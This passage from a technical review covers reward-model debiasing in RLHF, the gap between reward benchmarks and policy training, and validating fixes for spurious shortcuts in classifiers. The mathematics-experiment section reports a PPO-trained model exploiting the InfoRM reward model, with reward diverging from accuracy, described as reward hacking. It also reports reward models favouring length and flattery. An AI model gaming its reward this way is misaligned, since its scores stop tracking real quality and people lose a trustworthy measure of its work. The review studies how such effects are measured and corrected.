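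PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for ordinary training on the same base model and 87.0% for the best competing method. Its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery. But the features that GPT-4o rated as possible shortcuts also included creativity and helpfulness. A reward model whose scores didn't correlate with helpfulness would be of little use, so the benchmark gain may depend on keeping the penalty for that correlation weak.

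### Separating causes without naming the habit

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming the habits. Their method, CausalRM, splits the language model's representation $h$ into a "causal" part $z_c$ and a "non-causal" part $z_n$, and computes the reward from $z_c$ alone. Leaving out the weights, the training loss is

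$$L_{\text{preference}}(z_c) + \lVert h - d(z_c, z_n)\rVert^2 - L_{\text{adversary}}(z_n) + \text{KL}(z_c) + \text{KL}(z_n).$$

The second term requires a decoder $d$ to rebuild $h$ from the two parts, so that together they keep the information in $h$. An adversary learns to predict the evaluator's choice from $z_n$, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to prevent this. The KL terms limit how much information each part can hold.

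This objective does not distinguish a habit from a real quality if both predict the evaluator's choice. In the worked example, length predicts the choice, so the adversary would push it out of $z_n$. The decoder still needs length, which would push it into $z_c$, where it can affect the reward.

CausalRM lost little accuracy when a habit was planted in the data. Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in training, and to 30% of both in testing. On test data from the same source, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy relative to training without the phrase, while CausalRM lost 1.7. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information but does not split the representation, lost 4.0. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from limiting information, which penalizes the model for keeping minor clues.

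#### What a guarantee requires

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove when it is possible to recover the variables that an evaluator's habit does not affect. Like the results on matched pairs, the theorems show that these variables can be recovered as a block, not one by one.

The first theorem requires a measure of the habit, such as length. The variables worth keeping must be independent of this measure, and the distribution of the other variables must change with it in a rich enough way. Two values of the measure can be enough. The method, CARD, trains a variational autoencoder with separate parts for the two kinds of variable, penalises dependence between the measure and the part for the variables worth keeping, and fits the reward model to that part alone.

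The second theorem does not require measuring the habit. It uses several evaluators, each of whom bases their preferences on some of the variables, and recovers the variables that all of them use. These are the right variables only if every evaluator cares about every real quality and no irrelevant feature influences all of them. If every evaluator likes flattery, for example, the method treats flattery as a real quality. The theorem also assumes that each evaluator's reward is a linear function of the variables.

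Ng and colleagues tested CARD on text with known habits, using the small language models BERT and GPT-2. They varied how often the habit agreed with the right answer and recorded the lowest accuracy:

| Reward model | Planted flattery | Concepts in shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47% | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues' penalty | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

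CARD was the only method clearly better than random scores in both tests, but it still got more than a third of comparisons wrong.

### When the habit is part of the quality

All these methods need some source of information about what should count in an answer. Bharadwaj, Wang, Ye and their colleagues name the evaluator's habits in advance, while Srivastava and colleagues ask a language model to name the qualities that should count. If that model treats longer answers as more complete, its rubrics can reintroduce the preference for length.

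Evaluators could also state their reasons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If the large box is always red in training, the choices alone cannot show whether size or colour matters, but the reason "because it picks up the large box" can. The method turns the stated reason into a vector $\psi$ and divides the representation $\phi$ of the robot's behaviour into a part along that vector and a remainder:

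$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel.$$

Training makes $\phi_\parallel$ explain the preference and discourages $\phi_\perp$ from doing so. In experiments with simulated robots, this gave up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of other methods when conditions changed, and up to twice the performance on new tasks. It may work less well for chatbots, because someone who chose a flattering answer may sincerely say that it was clearer.

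Length and tone can also affect how good an answer is. An answer that lists all the side effects of a drug usually needs to be longer than one that leaves some out. Suppose 70% of long answers and 40% of short ones are complete. If a reward model must approve the same share of both, its error rates on the two add up to at least 30 percentage points, by the same argument as for two hospitals with different disease rates. The marginal penalty pushes the model towards equal approval rates, and CARD discards any variable that depends on length.

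Edits can target padding more precisely, but they need care because they may also add useful content. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the "verbose" answer about exercise adds that people should jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day, a detail a reader might reasonably value. A habit can also reverse from one task to another. On mathematics problems, the reward models that Yang and colleagues compared with CausalRM tended to give longer solutions lower scores, so a general penalty on length would have made them worse.

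Agreement with people is a useful check on these choices, but people have habits too. When an answer can be verified as right or wrong, its correctness is better evidence.

### What happens to the trained language models

Reward benchmarks test whether a model ranks existing answers correctly. During training, a language model keeps producing new answers, which can expose errors in the reward model that the benchmark missed. Best-of-N selection is an intermediate case, in which the reward model picks the best of several newly generated answers without further training the language model.

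Malik and colleagues found that, across 113 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 selection. The scores were much worse at predicting the results of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Among reward models of the same lineage as the language model, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results after training.

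Yang and colleagues' experiments on mathematics show how large the gap can be. These are averages over five benchmarks that differ from the training data:

| Reward model | Ranks answers correctly | Language model's accuracy after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

Without reinforcement learning, the language model scored 80.0%. InfoRM ranked answers almost as well as the ordinary reward model, but using it for reinforcement learning badly degraded the language model. On test problems like those in training, InfoRM's predicted reward diverged sharply from accuracy as training went on, which is typical of reward hacking. CausalRM did best, but it beat GoalRM, an earlier method that does not split the representation, by only 1.1 points.

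The evidence for open-ended conversation is weaker because other language models acted as judges. On familiar kinds of prompts, Qwen3-Max preferred the model trained with CausalRM in 54.8% of comparisons and the one trained with an ordinary reward model in 12.1%. Ye and colleagues report higher win rates and moderate answer lengths with PRISM, both in best-of-8 selection and after training a language model on pairs labelled by the reward model. Crome's evidence comes from best-of-N selection, where GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice from 32 candidates in 45.5% of cases and RRM's in 22.0%. These wins could partly reflect the judges' own stylistic biases.

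Wang and colleagues' experiment with a planted phrase avoids this problem because a program can count the phrase, and the mathematics experiment avoids it because the problems have known answers. These two experiments are therefore the best evidence that changing the reward model can improve the language model trained on it. Both used language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and neither shows how well the methods would work against unknown habits in a much more capable model.

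## Choosing a model and checking that the fix worked

Almost every method for removing a shortcut has settings that developers usually choose by accuracy on validation data, which are held back from training but normally contain the same artifact. Suppose a validation set has 200 patients, half of them sick, and the scanner used predicts the diagnosis for all but four. Model A predicts the diagnosis from the scanner alone, so it scores 98%. Model B detects the disease itself, with 92% accuracy on either scanner. Choosing by validation accuracy would therefore select Model A, even though it relies entirely on the artifact.

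| | Validation: scanner matches 98% | Scanner uninformative: 50% | Scanner reversed: 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (scanner) | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| Model B (disease) | 92% | 92% | 92% |

Validation accuracy can favour a model that relies on the shortcut. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports this pattern in text classification. Ordinary training beat IRM on validation data in all nine combinations of three datasets and three ways of creating the shortcut, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. When the shortcut was reversed, IRM won all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. Reversal is an unusually harsh test, but choosing by validation accuracy would have picked the model that did worse on it every time.

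### Where the validation data come from

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method for handling new environments is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. There are three main sources of data for that choice:

| Validation data | Assumption | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back examples from the training sources | The artifact will go with the label as often in deployment as in training | Rewards the shortcut |
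| A source left out of training | The next source will differ from the training sources much as this one does | Misses artifacts that all the sources share |
| A small labelled sample from the target | The sample represents the cases the model will meet there | Needs new labels and cannot double as the final test |

Leaving out a source helps only if the artifact is less reliable there. In the 90%/95% example, the core-only model does better on data from a left-out hospital only if the artifact agrees with the label less than 90% of the time there.

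A target sample avoids this problem, but a small one gives only rough estimates. If a model gets 80 of 100 target patients right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 71% to 87%. That is precise enough to reject model A but not to choose between two similar settings.

If the artifact has labels, developers can also average the accuracies of the four groups, which gives model A 50% and model B 92% even on the skewed validation set. The rare groups need enough patients to estimate their accuracy.

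### What happens with two validation examples per group

Delzer and Bender tested five correction methods on image datasets with very few such exceptions:

| Dataset | Task | Artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
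| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast of each of two hospitals |
| Follicles | How mature is the ovarian follicle? | Its size |

The first four datasets had two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the artifact matched the class in 98% of images, which left eight training images and two validation images in each of the two rare groups. In the asymmetric version, the artifact was split 98/2 in one class and evenly in the other, so only one group was rare. Follicles kept its natural distribution, in which size matched maturity in 82% of 1,507 images.

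Two of the methods were last-layer retraining and group DRO. The others use explanations of the model's behaviour:

- P-ClArC estimates the direction $v$ in which representations with and without the artifact differ, using images of one class. It then gives every image the same value along $v$.
- RR-ClArC leaves the representation $a$ in place but adds the penalty $\lambda\,(\nabla_a f \cdot v)^2$, which discourages the output $f$ from changing along $v$.
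- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each image until the model changes its prediction. A teacher then judges whether the true class changed. If it did not, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

The uncorrected models seemed to work very well in validation. On symmetric Camelyon17, the model scored 99.0% on validation images but 55.3% on a balanced test set and 9.2% on the worst group.

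The next table gives average group accuracy on the test data, in percent. Where there are two numbers, the first comes from true artifact labels and the second from labels estimated with SpRAy, which clusters heat maps. CFKD uses no artifact labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 52.1 / 52.1 |
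| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 73.9 / 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
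| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.8 / 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 |

With true labels, last-layer retraining gained an average of 4.2 points over the nine versions, group DRO 6.6, P-ClArC 10.6 and RR-ClArC 14.3. CFKD gained 19.4 and came first on six versions. On asymmetric Camelyon17, however, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why.

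This ranking probably overstates CFKD's advantage. Bender helped to develop it, and its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which gave it information that the other methods lacked. The set-up also put the other methods at a disadvantage. Last-layer retraining usually had only 32 images, which the network had mostly memorised, and it did much better on Follicles, where it had 372. Group DRO was used to repair trained models instead of training new ones.

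#### Estimated labels

SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine versions. Automatic clustering almost never succeeded, so the researchers usually outlined the clusters by hand. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, only 6 of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to one rare group belonged there. SpRAy also grouped some images by artifacts that nobody had planned, such as a black bar in tissue images from one hospital.

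On those five versions, using estimated labels instead of true ones lowered performance by an average of between 0.8 points (group DRO) and 3.9 points (last-layer retraining). With estimated labels, RR-ClArC did worse on Follicles than the uncorrected model.

#### Why tuning became unreliable

When a group has two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Classifying one more of them correctly therefore raises the average accuracy of the four groups by 12.5 points, which is more than last-layer retraining, group DRO or P-ClArC gained on average.

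Comparing many models makes this worse. A model that is right on half of all rare images has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four validation examples right. If someone tries 30 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 86%. But a model that is right on 92% of rare images will miss at least one of the four 28% of the time.

In Delzer and Bender's experiments, validation sometimes favoured worse settings. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, it favoured applying P-ClArC after the first layer, but applying it after the sixth gave the best test result. On Follicles, calculating $v$ differently would have raised P-ClArC's test score from 76.6% to 81.1%, but validation favoured the worse version. With estimated labels, RR-ClArC's validation scores on Follicles were no better than a random choice. Group DRO had only one main setting to tune and gave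 steadier results. When there are few rare examples, it therefore makes sense to collect more of them first and to try fewer settings.

### Why pooled data cannot identify the artifact

More data from the same mixture would fix the small samples, but would not show which feature is the artifact. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give a minimal example with two features, which we can call shape and colour. Each points to one of two equally common labels:

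| | Colour right | Colour wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shape right | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Shape wrong | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Overall, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. Two different histories produce exactly this table if each of two sources supplies half the data:

| | Shape agrees (source 1, source 2) | Colour agrees (source 1, source 2) | Stable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | 75%, 75% | 80%, 90% | Shape |
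| History 2 | 80%, 70% | 85%, 85% | Colour |

A method that receives only the pooled inputs and labels cannot distinguish the histories, so whatever feature it chooses will be wrong for one of them. A validation set drawn from the same pool doesn't help, because it would also be identical under both histories. Lin and colleagues prove that such an alternative explanation exists for any pooled dataset in which a spurious feature is correlated with the label.

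They then built both histories from images of coloured digits. In the test data, the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time:

| Method | Uses source labels | Accuracy when shape is stable | Accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

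Learning from Failure gives more weight to examples that a first network gets wrong, and EIIL uses a first network to guess each example's source. Both assume that the first network relies mainly on the artifact. Just Train Twice makes a similar assumption, which worked on Waterbirds but may not hold on other datasets.

#### What breaks the tie

Source labels break the tie in this example because they show which rate changes. Other recorded information $Z$, such as the date or place, can do the same. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses $Z$ to divide the data into artificial sources, choosing the division that makes unstable features most visible. It needs two conditions:

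1. Once the stable features are known, $Z$ carries no further information about the label: $Y \perp Z \mid X_{\text{stable}}$.
2. For every spurious feature, some division based on $Z$ changes how well that feature predicts the label.

A hospital's name violates the first condition if disease rates differ between hospitals. In the earlier example, patients with the same finding had a 79% risk of disease at one hospital and a 32% risk at the other, so ZIN could reject a core feature. Reweighting the patients to equalise the hospitals' disease rates would avoid this.

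The choice of $Z$ also mattered in experiments. On a task where gender was linked to smiling, ordinary training scored 47.6% in the worst test environment. ZIN scored the same when $Z$ was one other facial attribute, but 67.3% when it was seven. IRM, which had the gender labels, scored 75.0%. When models were trained on satellite data from other regions and tested on Africa, ZIN scored 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. Climate helps to predict land cover directly, so it breaks the first condition.

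Knowledge from outside the dataset can also help choose between models that fit the data equally well. A radiologist knows that a metal token does not cause pneumonia, and removing the token from the images puts that knowledge into the training data.

### When validation accuracy does carry over

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that choosing a model by ordinary validation accuracy often works. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy on shifted data. The results often fell on a nearly straight line when plotted on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The line explained 99.7% of the variation for 1,060 models tested on CIFAR-10 and a newly collected version of that image dataset, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing the settings, training time or amount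 of data moved models along the line but rarely off it.

The line was less regular or absent for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 images, for one version of a dataset of wildlife photographs, and for Camelyon17. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy on tissue from familiar hospitals scored between about 50% and 95% on tissue from a new one. Averaging ten training runs per model did not remove this spread, and strong data augmentation only reduced it.

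Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark with such a line cannot test for shortcuts, because its shift does not make the spurious correlation harmful. The 90%/95% example shows how this can happen. Take models that follow the artifact in a share $t$ of the cases where it conflicts with the core feature, and let $\rho$ be how often the artifact agrees with the label after the shift. Then

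$$\text{accuracy before} = 0.90 + 0.05\,t, \qquad \text{accuracy after} = 0.90 + (\rho - 0.90)\,t.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.92, the shift makes the artifact less reliable, but the models that use it most still score highest both before and after the shift. If $\rho$ is 0.50, the ranking reverses after the shift. A benchmark with the milder shift would therefore give the highest scores to the models that rely most on the artifact.

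Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and show that the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy then disappears. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed that relationship. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that sharply change a correlation. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) adds their advice not to average results across datasets, since an average can hide the informative ones.

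Other studies found that models that performed better before a shift sometimes performed worse after it. Teney, Lin and colleagues report this on several real datasets. An earlier version of their paper, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes* (2022), lists Camelyon17 and four of five other datasets. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features can be enough to reverse the relationship between performance before and after a shift.

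The pattern can also be present in part of a benchmark when, over the full test set, models with higher accuracy before the shift also have higher accuracy after it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for subsets of test examples on which higher accuracy before the shift went with lower accuracy after it. Some of these subsets contained more than half the test set. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, because a search like this could simply collect difficult examples.

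Miller and colleagues' measurements are compatible with these objections. A stronger network may recognise the disease better than a weaker one while relying on the scanner just as much. Accuracy would then rise on both validation data and new data, without showing that either network is safe. Validation accuracy is a reasonable guide when new data come from a similar collection process, but a poor one when a known artifact predicts the label and that link may change.

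### A checklist for accepting a fix

These checks need data that played no part in training or selection. It also helps to set the pass marks before seeing the results.

1. Train a fresh probe that is more flexible than any classifier used in the fix, and test it on new patients with the same diagnosis. If the fix was supposed to remove the artifact from the representation, the probe should do no better than its control. If the fix changed only the final classifier, the probe will still find the artifact, so check instead whether editing the artifact changes predictions.

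2. Report worst-group accuracy with a confidence interval. If the model gets 90 of 100 patients in a group right, the 95% interval runs from 82% to 95%. The lowest of several noisy scores also tends to be too low. With four groups of 20 patients and a true accuracy of 90% in each, the worst group will score 80% or less 43% of the time.

3. Test the old and new models on a source that neither has seen, with several training runs of each. One source is weak evidence. If the new model wins at five out of five, chance alone would produce that result only 1 time in 32.

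4. Test other known artifacts, separately and together. Treating the background in UrbanCars made a misleading object more harmful, and Alavi's certificate covers only the edits that someone tested.

5. Measure the cost to the main task. Some loss on data like the training set is normal if the artifact carried real information there, as in the 90%/95% example. In such a case, a fix that costs nothing may not have changed much. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found a cost in two vision-language models: the more examples with spurious correlations their fine-tuning data contained, the better they did on such examples and the worse on ordinary ones. Check the model's stated probabilities too, since a fix can make them less accurate.

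6. Repeat the checks after any change of scanner, software or labelling rule. Labels for new patients may take months to arrive, but scanning some patients on both the old and new machines gives an earlier warning. If the model's answer stays the same for all of 60 patients, the new machine probably changes fewer than 5% of its answers.
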